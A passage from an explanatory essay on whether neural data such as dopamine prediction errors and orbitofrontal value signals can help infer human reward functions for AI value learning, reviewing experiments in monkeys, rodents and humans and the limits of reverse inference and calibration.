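δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where V is again the state value. Rearranging gives

r = δ + V(s) − γV(s′).

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a review of what neuroscience could offer AI safety, suggests this as a way to estimate the brain's reward function without full inverse reinforcement learning. It warns that the brain's reward circuits carry a mixture of signals, which change over time and depend on internal states such as hunger.

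The formula also needs the state values, because errors alone can be very misleading. Caplin and Dean describe a 1993 experiment by Schultz, Apicella and Ljungberg in which a monkey learned that a tone meant fruit juice was coming. Its dopamine neurons then responded to the tone and not to the juice. The juice was as good as before, but the monkey already expected it, so r and V(s) cancelled out. Anyone who mistook the errors for rewards would wrongly conclude that the monkey liked the tone and was indifferent to the juice.

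Nor do the errors remove potential-based shaping, the ambiguity that made coffee look worthless to the woman in the café example. This is a derivation from the definitions and not an experimental finding. Under the shaped reward r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the total from any state s is lower by Φ(s), so someone who has fully learned the state values has V′ = V − Φ. Her prediction error is then

δ′ = r′ + γV′(s′) − V′(s)
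= r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γV(s′) − γΦ(s′) − V(s) + Φ(s)
= r + γV(s′) − V(s) = δ.

In the café example, the state values under the original reward are 5.5 at home, 5 at the gym and 0 at the café. Under the shaped reward they are 0.5, 0 and 0.

| | r | δ | Shaped r′ | δ′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home to café | 5 | 5 + 0 − 5.5 = −0.5 | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |
| Home to gym | 1 | 1 + 4.5 − 5.5 = 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0 − 0.5 = 0 |
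| Gym to café | 5 | 5 + 0 − 5 = 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 |

A perfect recording of her prediction errors would therefore be the same whether she loved coffee or thought it worthless. The prediction error δ is a shaped version of r, with V as the potential.

This failure occurs because noisy choices already reveal an action's advantage, meaning how much better it is than what the person would typically do in that state. The prediction error after an action, averaged over what might happen next, equals that advantage. Prediction errors could still provide information about the planner. If the man in the canteen takes cake on impulse while his brain rates salad higher, he may have a negative prediction error as he reaches for the plate that his behaviour would not show.

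Errors recorded during learning look more promising, but they reveal r only if the observer knows what the learner expected at the start. A complete novice who expects nothing has V = 0 everywhere, so δ = r, but adults rarely start with no expectations. If a learner's initial state values are lower by exactly Φ, and each error moves them by the same fraction, the errors match at every step of learning.

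### What a state-value signal would add

A calibrated signal of state value would remove the ambiguity, even without prediction errors, because it would distinguish a value of 5 at the gym from a value of 0. Choices give the advantage of each action, and adding the state value gives the expected total, Q(s,a). Skalse and colleagues prove that knowing Q rules out shaping. The reward can then vary only in how it is divided among the possible results of a single action, with its average unchanged.

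Calibration requires the errors and state values to be measured on the same scale. Suppose the observer has the woman's errors right but reads her state values at a tenth of their true size. The formula then gives rewards of 0.1 for the gym and 0.05 for going straight to the café, when the true rewards are 1 and 5. These rewards still explain all her outings. But when the café starts closing early, an assistant relying on them would send her to the gym and she would miss her coffee. Any mismatch between the two scales leaves a shaping term of this kind, which can't be detected from her behaviour in the old environment.

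A wrong zero point also distorts the recovered rewards. If every state value is too high by 10 and γ = 0.9, every recovered reward is too high by 1, which makes longer outings look better than they are. The formula also assumes that people discount the future at a constant rate. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a large body of behavioural research suggesting that hyperbolic discounting, in which the rate starts high and falls with delay, describes people better.

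In *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, researchers calibrated a neural signal in a narrow case. They first used monkeys' choices between gambles to measure how much the animals valued different amounts of a drink. They then found that the dopamine response to a drink followed the slope of that utility curve, which is how much value a little more would add. They couldn't safely have assumed this in advance, and they could discover it only because they already had a measure of utility from choices. No such measure is available for the questions on which people hope to use brain data to overrule the evidence from behaviour.

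### The brain's states and the experimenter's

So far s has stood for the situation a person is actually in, but the brain can compute expectations only from the situation the person believes they are in. In *Belief state representation in the dopamine system*, researchers trained mice for a long time on two situations with different amounts of water, then gave them amounts in between. The dopamine response did not simply rise with the amount. A model that includes the mouse's beliefs accounts for this. A drink slightly larger than the small one pleasantly surprises a mouse that thinks it is in the small-drink situation, but a still larger drink can disappoint a mouse that now thinks it is in the large-drink situation. An observer who ignored these beliefs would conclude from the dopamine response that the mouse sometimes prefers less water to more.

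The joint likelihood must therefore include beliefs among its unknowns. In *Neurally Revealed Preference and Beliefs over Resolving Uncertainty*, Bucher, Yan and colleagues illustrate this with prediction errors in people. A large error means that a reward was highly valued, unexpected, or both. They designed an fMRI experiment to separate value from surprise, in which a wheel of fortune gradually reveals the chance of winning $50 or $25. At a random moment, participants state what chance of winning $50 they would find as attractive as the wheel's gamble. In 2022 they reported a pilot with 55 people and no scanning, in which the answers closely tracked the real chances when the two prizes were the same. Scanning was still under way for the harder test of whether signals from the ventral striatum would agree with the answers.

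The neuroscientist Xaq Pitkow and his collaborators infer beliefs and rewards together. In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) assume that an animal acts sensibly given beliefs that may be wrong. They test the method on a simulated animal foraging at two boxes, where food appears and disappears and a coloured light gives an unreliable hint. Food appears with a probability of 15% per time step in one box and 10% in the other, but the animal believes the probabilities are 20% and 15%. Opening a box subtracts 0.3 from its reward, and each step of travel subtracts 0.2, where food is worth 1. The method searches for the beliefs and penalties that make the animal's actions most likely, given the colours it saw, and the search recovered both. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) extends the method to tasks with continuous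 movement.

The group added neural data in *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020). They fit the model to behaviour to estimate what the agent believed at each moment, then looked for those beliefs in the neural activity. The method again recovered the right answers, though for simulated agents with simulated neurons. It also relies on the strong assumption that the planner is always rational given the animal's beliefs. This rules out acting on impulse, so the man in the canteen must either love cake or be mistaken about something.

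Work on real neurons has begun with a similar task. In *Population coding of strategic variables during foraging in freely moving macaques*, researchers recorded neural activity in monkeys that pushed buttons at food boxes. They took the activity just before each push as an estimate of the monkey's expectations, and tried to use it to predict whether he would switch boxes and how long he would wait next. A monkey that overestimates his chances should be quicker to switch after a push that brings no food. Estimates like these could supply the missing beliefs in a joint likelihood, even if value itself could never be read from neural activity.

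### NeuRL

*NeuRL* (Kalweit, Kalweit and colleagues, 2022) is the clearest attempt to connect inverse reinforcement learning with recorded neurons. Rats learned to hold down a lever for 1.6 seconds, until they felt a vibration in the paw, and then to let go within 0.6 seconds for sugar water. The neural data came from an area that helps plan and prepare forelimb movements in two rats, with 30 neurons recorded over 104 trials in one and 33 neurons over 184 trials in the other.

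Kalweit and colleagues divide each trial into steps of 0.2 seconds, and at each step the rat either holds or lets go. The method then has three stages:

1. It infers a reward for holding and for letting go at each step from how often the rat did each, assuming noisy choice. The calculation runs backwards from the end of the trial.
2. It trains a neural network to predict these rewards from the firing of the recorded neurons. The time since the trial began is an extra input, because the firing data is sparse.
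3. For new trials, it turns neural activity into predicted rewards, computes Q from them, and uses Q to predict when the rat will let go.

The researchers compared NeuRL with a neural-network classifier and a logistic regression, which go straight from neural activity to actions, and with random guessing.

| | Rat 1, exact step | Rat 1, within 0.4 s | Rat 2, exact step | Rat 2, within 0.4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
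| NeuRL | 36% | 59% | 44% | 70% |
| Neural-network classifier | 21% | 37% | 34% | 52% |
| Logistic regression | 15% | 29% | 33% | 47% |
| Random | 4% | 29% | 12% | 46% |

NeuRL is much more accurate than the alternatives in both rats, though results varied by around ten percentage points across the ten data splits. It's less clear how much of that accuracy comes from the neural data. A trained rat lets go at fairly regular times, so a model that used only elapsed time might do quite well, but the comparison doesn't include one.

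A second experiment gives better evidence that the recorded neurons matter. Kalweit and colleagues replaced the neural network in the second stage with a weighted sum of the neurons' average activity, then simulated switching off 60% of the cells that project to the area that executes forelimb movements. NeuRL predicted that switching them off during the response window would slow reactions, but that doing so while the rat was still holding would not. The team saw the same pattern when they used light to silence such cells in four other rats. Neither of the direct methods reproduced this pattern.

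None of this narrows the candidates, because NeuRL fits its reward to behaviour before it uses any neural data. With two possible actions, behaviour fixes only the difference between their rewards at each step. The overall level, which shaping can change, is set by a convention for solving the equations. A different convention would have given different rewards, and the network could have been trained on those instead. Neural data might have helped to choose between them, but NeuRL uses it only after the choice has been made. NeuRL therefore shows that an inferred reward is a useful intermediate step in predicting movement from neural activity, but it offers no evidence that neural activity improves the inference of rewards.

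### Dopamine predicted from behaviour

*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also starts from behaviour and uses brain data to check the answer. The data, from Markowitz and colleagues (2023), are 159 sequences from mice exploring an arena with no explicit rewards. Each sequence is a series of short actions of ten kinds, such as grooming and sniffing, with a simultaneous recording of dopamine in part of the striatum. The method infers a distribution of rewards, not just an average, for each step from one action to the next. The inferred rewards resembled the dopamine recordings, including some of their variability, although the method used only the behaviour to infer them.

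This is encouraging for inverse reinforcement learning but somewhat of a problem for the weak claim. To the extent that behaviour alone predicts the dopamine signal, recording the signal adds nothing to the joint likelihood. A recording is most useful where it differs from what behaviour predicts, but that is also where it is hardest to tell whether the difference is a discovery or the result of a wrong link function.

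The shaping result also limits what the dopamine data can show about reward. Markowitz and colleagues found that a simulated agent given the dopamine signal as its reward reproduced the order in which mice moved from one action to the next. We would expect this equally whether dopamine were the reward or a prediction error, because prediction errors are a shaped version of the reward and lead to the same behaviour in the same arena. The two interpretations predict different behaviour only when the environment changes.

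*NeuroAI for AI Safety* reports that studies generally infer rewards from behaviour first and then compare them with brain activity, and it calls inverse reinforcement learning conditioned on brain data underexplored. A direct test would infer an animal's rewards twice from the same sessions, once from behaviour alone and once from behaviour and brain activity together, using the joint likelihood with a link function calibrated on other choices. The experimenters would then change the arena's layout or the timing of the food and see which set of rewards better predicted what the animal did next.

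## Which brain activity tracks subjective value

Any link function has to start from brain activity that changes with value, and neuroscientists have been looking for it in single neurons since around 2000. They use choices, bids or ratings to estimate subjective value, which is how much an option is worth to a person or animal. This is much narrower than a value function. The experiments can measure a liking for grape juice, but they rarely involve anything like a father's hope that his daughter will still be able to swim after his death.

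### Monkeys, juice and the orbitofrontal cortex

Much of the field builds on an experiment that Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad published in 2006, in which monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. Suppose a monkey prefers grape juice to apple juice, but is equally likely to choose one drop of grape or three drops of apple. Then a drop of grape is worth three times as much to him as a drop of apple. This indifference point lets the experimenters express every offer in a single unit, such as drops of apple juice.

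Padoa-Schioppa and Assad recorded neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), the part of the frontal lobe above the eye sockets. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, describe three classes of cell from that experiment:

- offer value cells, whose firing varies with the value of one particular juice on offer
- chosen value cells, whose firing varies with the value of whichever juice the monkey chooses
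- chosen juice cells, whose firing depends on which juice he chooses but not on how much of it he gets

The chosen value cells are the most interesting for value learning. Such a cell fires about equally whether the monkey takes one drop of grape juice or three drops of apple juice. The three variables explained the recordings better than alternatives such as the total value of both offers. The cells' firing did not depend on which side a juice appeared on or which way the monkey moved his eyes to choose it, so the cells were not just preparing a movement.

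In later experiments, OFC activity also changed with the probability of getting the juice, the delay before it came and the effort it took. In a study by Watson and Platt, male macaques gave up some juice to look at pictures of females' hindquarters, and OFC activity followed the trade-off they made. Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021), in *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, offered monkeys bundles of two rewards, one of which they tired of faster than the other. As the monkeys became sated, the neurons' responses followed the uneven fall in value shown by the animals' choices, so the neurons were not responding only to sweetness.

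An offer value cell's response to apple juice does not depend on whether the alternative is grape juice or water. This helps explain why monkeys rarely choose in circles, taking A over B, B over C and C over A. But the response changes with the range of amounts on offer. Suppose a cell fires 5 times a second when there is no grape juice and 20 times a second for three drops, the most on offer that day. If the experimenters raise the maximum to ten drops, the cell will come to fire 20 times a second for ten drops instead. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that full adjustment seems to take at least 10–20 trials.

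This rescaling doesn't change what the monkey prefers, according to *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017), so the rest of the decision circuit must correct for it. Anyone inferring value from the cell's activity would have to make the same correction. That is easy when the experimenter sets the range, but it would be much harder with a woman deciding whether to have children, because nobody knows what range of outcomes her neurons have adjusted to.

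### A common currency in human brains

The common currency hypothesis is that the brain puts different goods on a single scale of subjective value, so that it can compare a sandwich with a cinema ticket. Most of the human evidence comes from fMRI. Testing the hypothesis requires participants to reveal truthfully how much they value each good.

Many experimenters use the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak auction. A participant bids for a chocolate bar, and a computer then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than her bid, she buys the bar at that price. Otherwise she keeps her money. Suppose the bar is worth £2 to her. If she bids £3, she may have to pay £2.50, and if she bids £1, she may miss the chance to buy it for £1.50. So her best bid is what the bar is worth to her.

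*Economic value in the Brain* (Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues, 2023) pooled 24 fMRI studies of this kind, with 731 participants. Its conference version reports that higher bids went with more activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, and in parts of the frontal lobe. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), which lies low in the middle of the frontal lobe and overlaps with the inner part of the OFC, comes up repeatedly in such experiments. In *Neural activity in human ventromedial prefrontal cortex reflecting the intention to save* (2020), for example, the vmPFC was the only area whose activity during planning rose with participants' bids for the savings plan they had chosen.

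*Single-Dimensional Human Brain Signals for Two-Dimensional Economic Choice Options* (2021) tested the single scale by having 24 people value bundles of two goods. The study first used people's choices to find three sets of five bundles, where each person liked all the bundles in a set equally. In the auction, people then bid more for bundles from a better set, but about the same for any bundle within a set, whatever its mix of the two goods. The vmPFC was active during bidding.

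The largest synthesis is by Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013), in *The valuation system*, who combined 206 fMRI studies with 3,857 participants. They calculated what percentage of studies reported a peak of activity within 10 millimetres of each point in the brain. These are the highest percentages for activity that increased with value:

| Studies | vmPFC | Striatum, left / right |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 that reported such an increase | 23.5% | 42.0% / 40.5% |
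| While people were deciding (27) | 48.1% | 37.0% / 29.6% |
| When people received the outcome (140) | 24.3% | 37.9% / 37.1% |
| Outcome was money (82) | 26.8% | 43.9% / 46.3% |
| Outcome was a drink, smell, attractive face or similar (33) | 36.4% | 30.3% / 21.2% |

The percentages measure how well studies agree about location, not how closely activity follows value. They look low partly because the typical study had only 17 participants and researchers report only the peaks. Counting a peak anywhere in the vmPFC, rather than only near one point, raises the figure for decisions to 22 of 27 studies.

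Bartra and colleagues then looked for brain regions that met five criteria. Activity had to rise with value more often than it fell, and the rise had to appear during decisions, when people received the outcome, for money, and for other rewards. Only two areas met all five, one in the ventral striatum and one in the vmPFC, with a combined volume of about a teaspoon and a half.

That is good evidence for a common currency at the scale fMRI can resolve. Neighbouring groups of neurons within those patches could still handle money and juice separately. Value neurons recorded in monkeys also lie nearer the centre of the OFC than the value signals in most human scans. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai suggest several possible reasons, including the poor quality of fMRI signals from the central OFC and anatomical differences between the species.

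Activity in the anterior insula, a fold of cortex behind the temples, rises for both larger gains and larger losses, which suggests that it tracks arousal or importance instead of value. Parts of the striatum behave the same way. In 9 of 11 studies where people waited to find out whether they would win or lose money, activity at the same point in the striatum increased as the prospect got worse. Activity in these regions could therefore look much the same whether a person fears a loss or hopes for a gain.

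The vmPFC may avoid this problem, but only ten studies reported activity anywhere in the brain that was higher for smaller losses than for larger ones. Bartra and colleagues therefore could not rule out that the vmPFC signal stops varying with value when value is negative. In that case, it would not distinguish a dull holiday from a disastrous one, even if it could distinguish a good holiday from a wonderful one.

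Ariely and Berns, cited by Bartra and colleagues, give a rough estimate of how reliably an observer can infer reward from brain activity. Of the 1,351 imaging studies they examined, 68 involved reward. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, multiplied the odds that a study involved reward by nine, which raises the probability in that sample from 5% to about 32%. A likelihood ratio of nine is strong evidence, but an observer who inferred reward from this activity would still be wrong about two times out of three.

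### What happens when researchers interfere

A neuron's activity might track value because the neuron helps the animal choose, or only because it helps prepare the mouth for juice. Researchers can distinguish these cases by disturbing the neurons and seeing whether the animal's choices change.

Choices can change in two ways. Let q be the number of drops of apple juice on offer for each drop of grape. Leaving aside the order of the offers, experimenters describe the monkey's choices by

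P(chooses apple) = Φ(η ln(q/ρ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The relative value ρ is the ratio at which he is indifferent, and the steepness η measures how consistently he chooses. If ρ = 3 and η = 3, he takes four drops of apple over one of grape 81% of the time. If an intervention raises ρ to 4, this falls to 50%, because grape juice has become more valuable to him. If an intervention halves η instead, it falls to 67%. He values the juices as before but chooses more erratically.

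*Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (Ballesta, Shi and colleagues, 2020) shifted monkeys' preferences by electrically stimulating the OFC. The predicted direction of the shift depended on how offer value cells rescale to the range of each juice. If the cells have adjusted to a wide range of grape juice and a narrow range of apple juice, a few extra spikes represent more value in the grape cells than in the apple cells, so stimulating both should favour grape. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa, 2022) cites earlier evidence that currents of 25 microamps or more did produce biases that depended on the range. At 125 microamps, stimulation during the second of two offers also made choices more erratic, but a current that strong can spread to fibres serving other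 areas.

They therefore repeated the experiment with only 5 to 15 microamps. In 42 sessions with stimulation during the second offer, when the monkey could first compare the two, η fell but ρ did not change systematically. Error rates and response times stayed about the same, so the monkeys had not simply lost interest. In 49 sessions with stimulation during the first offer, choices were as consistent as before. These results are evidence that the OFC helps monkeys compare juices. In WashU Medicine's account of the 2020 experiment, Padoa-Schioppa suggested that people probably use the same circuit to choose careers and spouses, but no monkey experiment could show that.

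In rats, however, silencing the OFC did not change choices between foods. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018) trained six rats to choose between food pellets of different flavours, then used light to silence neurons in the medial OFC during half the trials. Over 50 sessions, the average indifference point was 1.65 pellets of the less preferred flavour to one of the preferred, both with and without the light, and choices were just as consistent. The test could have detected a change of about a tenth. The silencing did have an effect, since it disrupted the same rats' behaviour in another task where each reward takes more effort than the last. The team had earlier silenced the lateral OFC, also without affecting choices.

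In mice, however, silencing the lateral part caused erratic changes in relative value and made choices less consistent (Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues, 2020, *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*). Ballesta and colleagues describe the mice as falling back on habits, such as licking on one side regardless of what was offered. Gardner and colleagues think several overlapping circuits can support economic choice, which would explain why their rats could still choose without one of them, but not why the mice did worse.

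Damage to the human vmPFC can severely impair decision-making. One patient, EVR, could spend hours deciding where to have dinner, driving to each restaurant to see how busy it was and still failing to choose. He also put all his savings into a business with a disreputable partner and went bankrupt. Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc (2023), in *Economic and social values in the brain*, reviewed group studies and found milder problems. Patients choose less consistently than other people, and in some studies they more often prefer A to B and B to C, but C to A. These effects are small, and patients can still make decisions readily. In a gambling task, they rated their winnings as pleasant, just as healthy people do.

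Patients do struggle to update their choices. After eating their fill of a food, they keep choosing the pictures that lead to it. Monkeys with damage to the central OFC have a similar problem, but Padoa-Schioppa and Cai note that such damage spares basic food preferences. That is hard to reconcile with their proposal that computing subjective value is the OFC's primary function, since an animal that still prefers one food to another must be getting the difference in value from somewhere other than the damaged area.

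The weak claim about neural data doesn't require any of these areas to cause choices, because a signal can track value without causing them. But knowing that a signal helps produce choices gives some reason to expect it to keep tracking value in new situations. That reason is stronger for monkeys choosing juice than for people making any kind of choice.

### Dopamine and the reward prediction error

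Dopamine neurons in the midbrain send fibres to the ventral striatum and the frontal cortex. If these neurons signal the reward prediction error, as the standard account holds, the striatal results in the table are harder to interpret. In most experiments a larger prize is also a more pleasant surprise, so activity when participants receive the prize could reflect its value or the surprise. Bartra and colleagues did not classify outcomes by what participants expected, because they could not determine this for many of the original studies.

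Dopamine responses seem to combine different aspects of a reward. Lak, Stauffer and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine prediction error responses integrate subjective value from different reward dimensions*, found that monkeys' responses to cues reflected the type, amount and riskiness of juice on one scale, in line with the animals' choices. But the responses also contain information that isn't about value. Takahashi and colleagues (2017), in *Dopamine neurons respond to errors in the prediction of sensory features of expected rewards*, found that rats' dopamine neurons responded to switches between chocolate and vanilla milk, which the rats liked about equally. A burst of dopamine activity may therefore mean that a reward is different from what the animal expected without being better.

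Dopamine neurons also differ from one another. *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (Dabney et al., 2020) uses recordings from mice that received unpredictable amounts of water. A medium-sized drink increased firing in some neurons and reduced it in others, as if they were comparing it with different predictions, some low and some high. Together, the neurons carried information about the whole distribution of likely rewards, not only the average. This could help an observer tell a safe option from a risky one with the same average. But an observer who recorded only a few of the neurons might mistake a high prediction in one neuron for the animal's overall expectation.

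A more radical alternative is that dopamine doesn't signal prediction errors at all. *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong et al., 2022) argues that animals learn by looking back from a reward to infer its cause, and that dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. When mice received sugar water at random times, their dopamine response grew with experience, whereas a simple prediction-error model predicts that it will stay level or shrink. However, *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian et al., 2025) found that the standard prediction-error account explained dopamine signals in mice well once the model included a realistic account of what the mice believed about the task. The backward-looking theory did not explain them well.

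The formulas in the previous section recover rewards from prediction errors. If Jeong and colleagues are right, putting dopamine recordings into those formulas would give numbers that aren't rewards.

### How much single neurons reveal

Neurons that track value are also found outside the OFC. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* lists a dozen studies that found them in many brain regions. Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo (2026), in *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom*, recorded from the amygdala, a small structure deep in the temporal lobe. They gave monkeys three gambles, a good, a middling and a bad one, and found the mixture of good and bad that each monkey liked as much as the middling gamble. The neurons responded equally to that mixture and the middling gamble, as a measure of subjective value should.

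Reward-related activity appears even less localised in recordings across the whole brain. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (International Brain Laboratory, 2025) reports recordings from 279 brain areas in 139 mice that turned a wheel in response to an image and received water for correct responses. Activity related to the reward was widespread, but the mice were not choosing between different rewards, and some of this activity may reflect licking.

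Within any one area, only some neurons track value. In *Irrational choices via a curvilinear representational geometry for value* (2024), the firing of 46 of 122 neurons (38%) in monkeys' vmPFC was related to the value of an offer. The proportion can be much lower when the test requires more than a correlation with one feature of the offer. In *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values* (Perkins and Rich, 2025), two monkeys chose between drinks that differed in sweetness and in the probability of receiving them, with each feature shown as a separate bar on a screen. At any moment, only about 10% of the 322 OFC neurons tracked both features of the chosen drink in the same direction, while 20–30% tracked just one. In a simpler experiment that varied only sweetness, a neuron that tracks sweetness would look like a value neuron.

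Direct recordings from human neurons are rare. Gill, Omidbeigi and colleagues (2025), in *Multiregional representations of intertemporal decision making in human single neurons*, recorded 193 units, each probably a single neuron, in nine epilepsy patients who chose between $10 later and a smaller sum immediately. They tried to predict each choice from the activity just before it:

| | OFC | Amygdala | Hippocampus |
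|---|---|---|---|
| Units that predicted the choice better than chance | 48 of 50 | 51 of 68 | 51 of 75 |
| Average accuracy of those units at their best moment | 60% | 58% | 59% |
| Accuracy of those units combined | 78% | 73% | 74% |

The combined figures are probably too high, because they pool units from different patients and use each unit at the moment when it predicted best. The units also predicted whether a choice was difficult, meaning that the patient valued the two options within about a dollar of each other. Amygdala units predicted difficulty about as well as they predicted the choice itself.

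The evidence that activity correlates with subjective value is therefore strongest for the vmPFC and ventral striatum in human scans, and for the OFC and amygdala in monkey recordings. It is strong for small goods such as snacks, juice and modest sums of money. Single neurons correlate with value much more weakly than the word "encode" suggests. A typical unit in the patients' OFC did no better than the imaginary decoder in the canteen. If errors are equally common in both directions, even a reading from the combined units has a likelihood ratio of only about 3.5. Those readings predicted the patient's upcoming choice, which an observer could have seen a moment later.

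## Whether value is represented in the brain at all

Brain activity can rise and fall with subjective value even if no part of the brain represents value. The best-known sceptics are Hayden and Niv, who wrote *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021). Benjamin Hayden had himself co-written some of the papers reporting value signals in monkeys' vmPFC.

Hayden and Niv use "value" to mean the worth of a single item, expressed as one number on a scale that covers every kind of good. An apple would have the same number whatever the other options were. This is closer to a reward r than to a state value V(s), which adds up rewards over time. They argue that the brain doesn't normally compute such numbers to make choices, though it may do so when it has to. The abstract of an earlier preprint, from 2020, went further and proposed that "value is not represented in the brain";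 it is reproduced in *Does economic value reside in the brain?* (2020), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution.

### What choices can reveal

Economists have mostly avoided this question. Milton Friedman compared the people in economic models to a billiards player who makes excellent shots as if he knew geometry. On this view, a model only has to predict what people choose. Neuroeconomists, who combine such models with brain recordings, usually also assume that the brain represents the value in the model.

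Researchers can measure value only through choices, bids and ratings, which often disagree. People may choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they turned down. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic proposed that people have no stored values to consult, and instead construct a preference when asked for one.

Preferences also change for reasons that seem unrelated to worth. Experimenters can make people choose a snack more often just by drawing their attention to it. Suppose a woman starts choosing a snack more often for this reason, and a neuron's response to it rises too. The neuron might track value, if the snack is now worth more to her, or only preference, if it isn't. To find out, the experimenters would need a case where her preference changes but the snack's value to her does not, and they can measure that value only through her preferences. Hayden and Niv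 call this the neuroeconomic relativity problem.

A good reply is that nobody has compared a thermometer with temperature itself either. People came to trust thermometers because different kinds agreed and their readings followed simple laws. Neuroscientists can look for similar laws, such as Caplin and Dean's conditions on prediction errors, and the amygdala neurons that Grabenhorst and colleagues recorded passed a similar test for value. Ballesta and colleagues, who include Padoa-Schioppa, agree that behaviour alone cannot show that people choose by comparing values, which is why they stimulated the OFC. But the thermometer analogy has a weakness, because choices and bids agree much less than thermometers do.

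The relativity problem is especially awkward for value learning. A neural signal that always matches a person's choices adds no information beyond those choices, and when the signal and the choices differ, someone has to decide which is better evidence of what the person values.

### Signals that rise with value

Suppose a woman in a scanner looks at pairs of holidays, and activity somewhere in her brain rises with the price she would pay for the better one. The activity could be tracking many other things:

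| What it might track | Why it would rise with value | How to tell the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | A wonderful holiday stands out | Show her a dreadful one, which also stands out |
| Attention | She looks longer at holidays she likes | Draw her eyes to a dull one |
| Confidence | She is sure that she prefers a wonderful holiday to a dull one | Offer her two wonderful ones |
| The coming action | She is getting ready to press a button | Tell her which button to press only after the recording |
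| Identity | Each holiday produces its own pattern, and some patterns happen to be stronger | Add different holidays that she likes equally |

These are real possibilities. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values or make predictions?*, list studies in which OFC neurons responded to an outcome's identity and location, the animal's chosen action and confidence, and the rules of the task. Experimenters can control for some of these variables, but they cannot fully control covert attention, which shifts without eye movement. Hayden and Niv also point out that a task with enough controls may become too contrived to resemble ordinary choice.

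Neurons that encode a juice's identity can easily be mistaken for neurons that encode its value. If neurons respond differently to three juices but don't encode value, each neuron's three responses can fall in six possible orders. One of them matches the monkey's order of preference and another is its exact reverse, so by chance a third of these neurons would seem to rise or fall steadily with value. With four options the share drops to 2 in 24, and with six to 2 in 720.

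Hayden and Niv apply this worry to an experiment by Rich and Wallis (2016), in which pictures stood for 0.05, 0.10, 0.18 or 0.30 millilitres of juice. A computer could identify the amount on offer from monkeys' OFC activity, but the neurons might represent four separate outcomes with no scale connecting them. Hayden and Niv suggest showing two 0.05 pictures together, a combination the monkey has never seen. If the neurons track value, they should respond as they do to the 0.10 picture. The second drop need not be as enjoyable as the first, because the total amount of juice is the same in both cases.

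They knew of no such test in 2021. The closest experiments are those on bundles and gambles described earlier, where neurons or fMRI signals responded similarly to different combinations that the subject liked equally. These results are hard to explain by the identity of the options. But they cannot separate value from preference, because the experimenters used the subject's preferences to decide which combinations were equal.

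Padoa-Schioppa's early recordings also answer part of the objection. A cell that fires equally for one drop of grape juice and three of apple is not encoding the number of drops or the flavour. Electrical stimulation biases choices in a direction that depends on the range of each juice, which we would expect if the cells carry the value of each offer but would have no reason to predict from attention or arousal. The evidence for value in monkeys choosing juice is therefore considerably stronger than covariation alone, and few human experiments have ruled out as many other explanations.

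### Reverse inference

Most experiments have people value things and then look for the resulting brain activity. Learning values from brain data requires reasoning in the opposite direction, from the activity to the valuing. In 2006 the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack drew attention to the weakness of this step, known as reverse inference.

How strongly activity in a brain area indicates valuing depends on how often the same activity occurs for other reasons. Suppose an area is active in 80% of scans where people are valuing something. If it is also active in 60% of all other scans, seeing activity there raises the probability that someone is valuing something from 50% to only 57%. If it is active in just 10% of the others, the probability rises to 89%. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, note that the regions usually studied in value experiments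 are often active in other experiments too, so they are closer to the 60% case than the 10% case.

Reverse inference isn't a fallacy if the observer allows for other explanations. The joint likelihood does this by averaging over link functions. The more likely other causes are to produce a signal, the closer its likelihood ratio is to 1.

### The same firing rate on different days

Even a neuron that tracks nothing but value may be hard to read. OFC cells rescale to the range on offer. If the rescaling is complete and the response is a straight line, a cell's firing rate f for an item of value v is

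f = f_min + (f_max − f_min) × (v − v_min) / (v_max − v_min),

where v_min and v_max are the lowest and highest values on offer recently.

Suppose a neuron in a woman's brain fires between 5 and 20 times a second. On Monday she looks at snacks and books worth up to £10 to her, and on Friday at holidays worth up to £1,000. A rate of 11 is two fifths of the way up the neuron's range, so it corresponds to £4 on Monday and £400 on Friday. An AI system that used Monday's calibration on Friday would estimate the value of a £400 holiday at £4.

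Including familiar items in both sessions should fix this if their values are spread across the new range, because two items of known value determine the line. Suppose the familiar items are only a £2 coffee and an £8 book, which produce rates of 8 and 17 on Monday and 5.03 and 5.12 on Friday. Friday's difference is far too small to measure in a noisy neuron. To choose items that span the new range, the experimenters must already know how much she values some expensive things.

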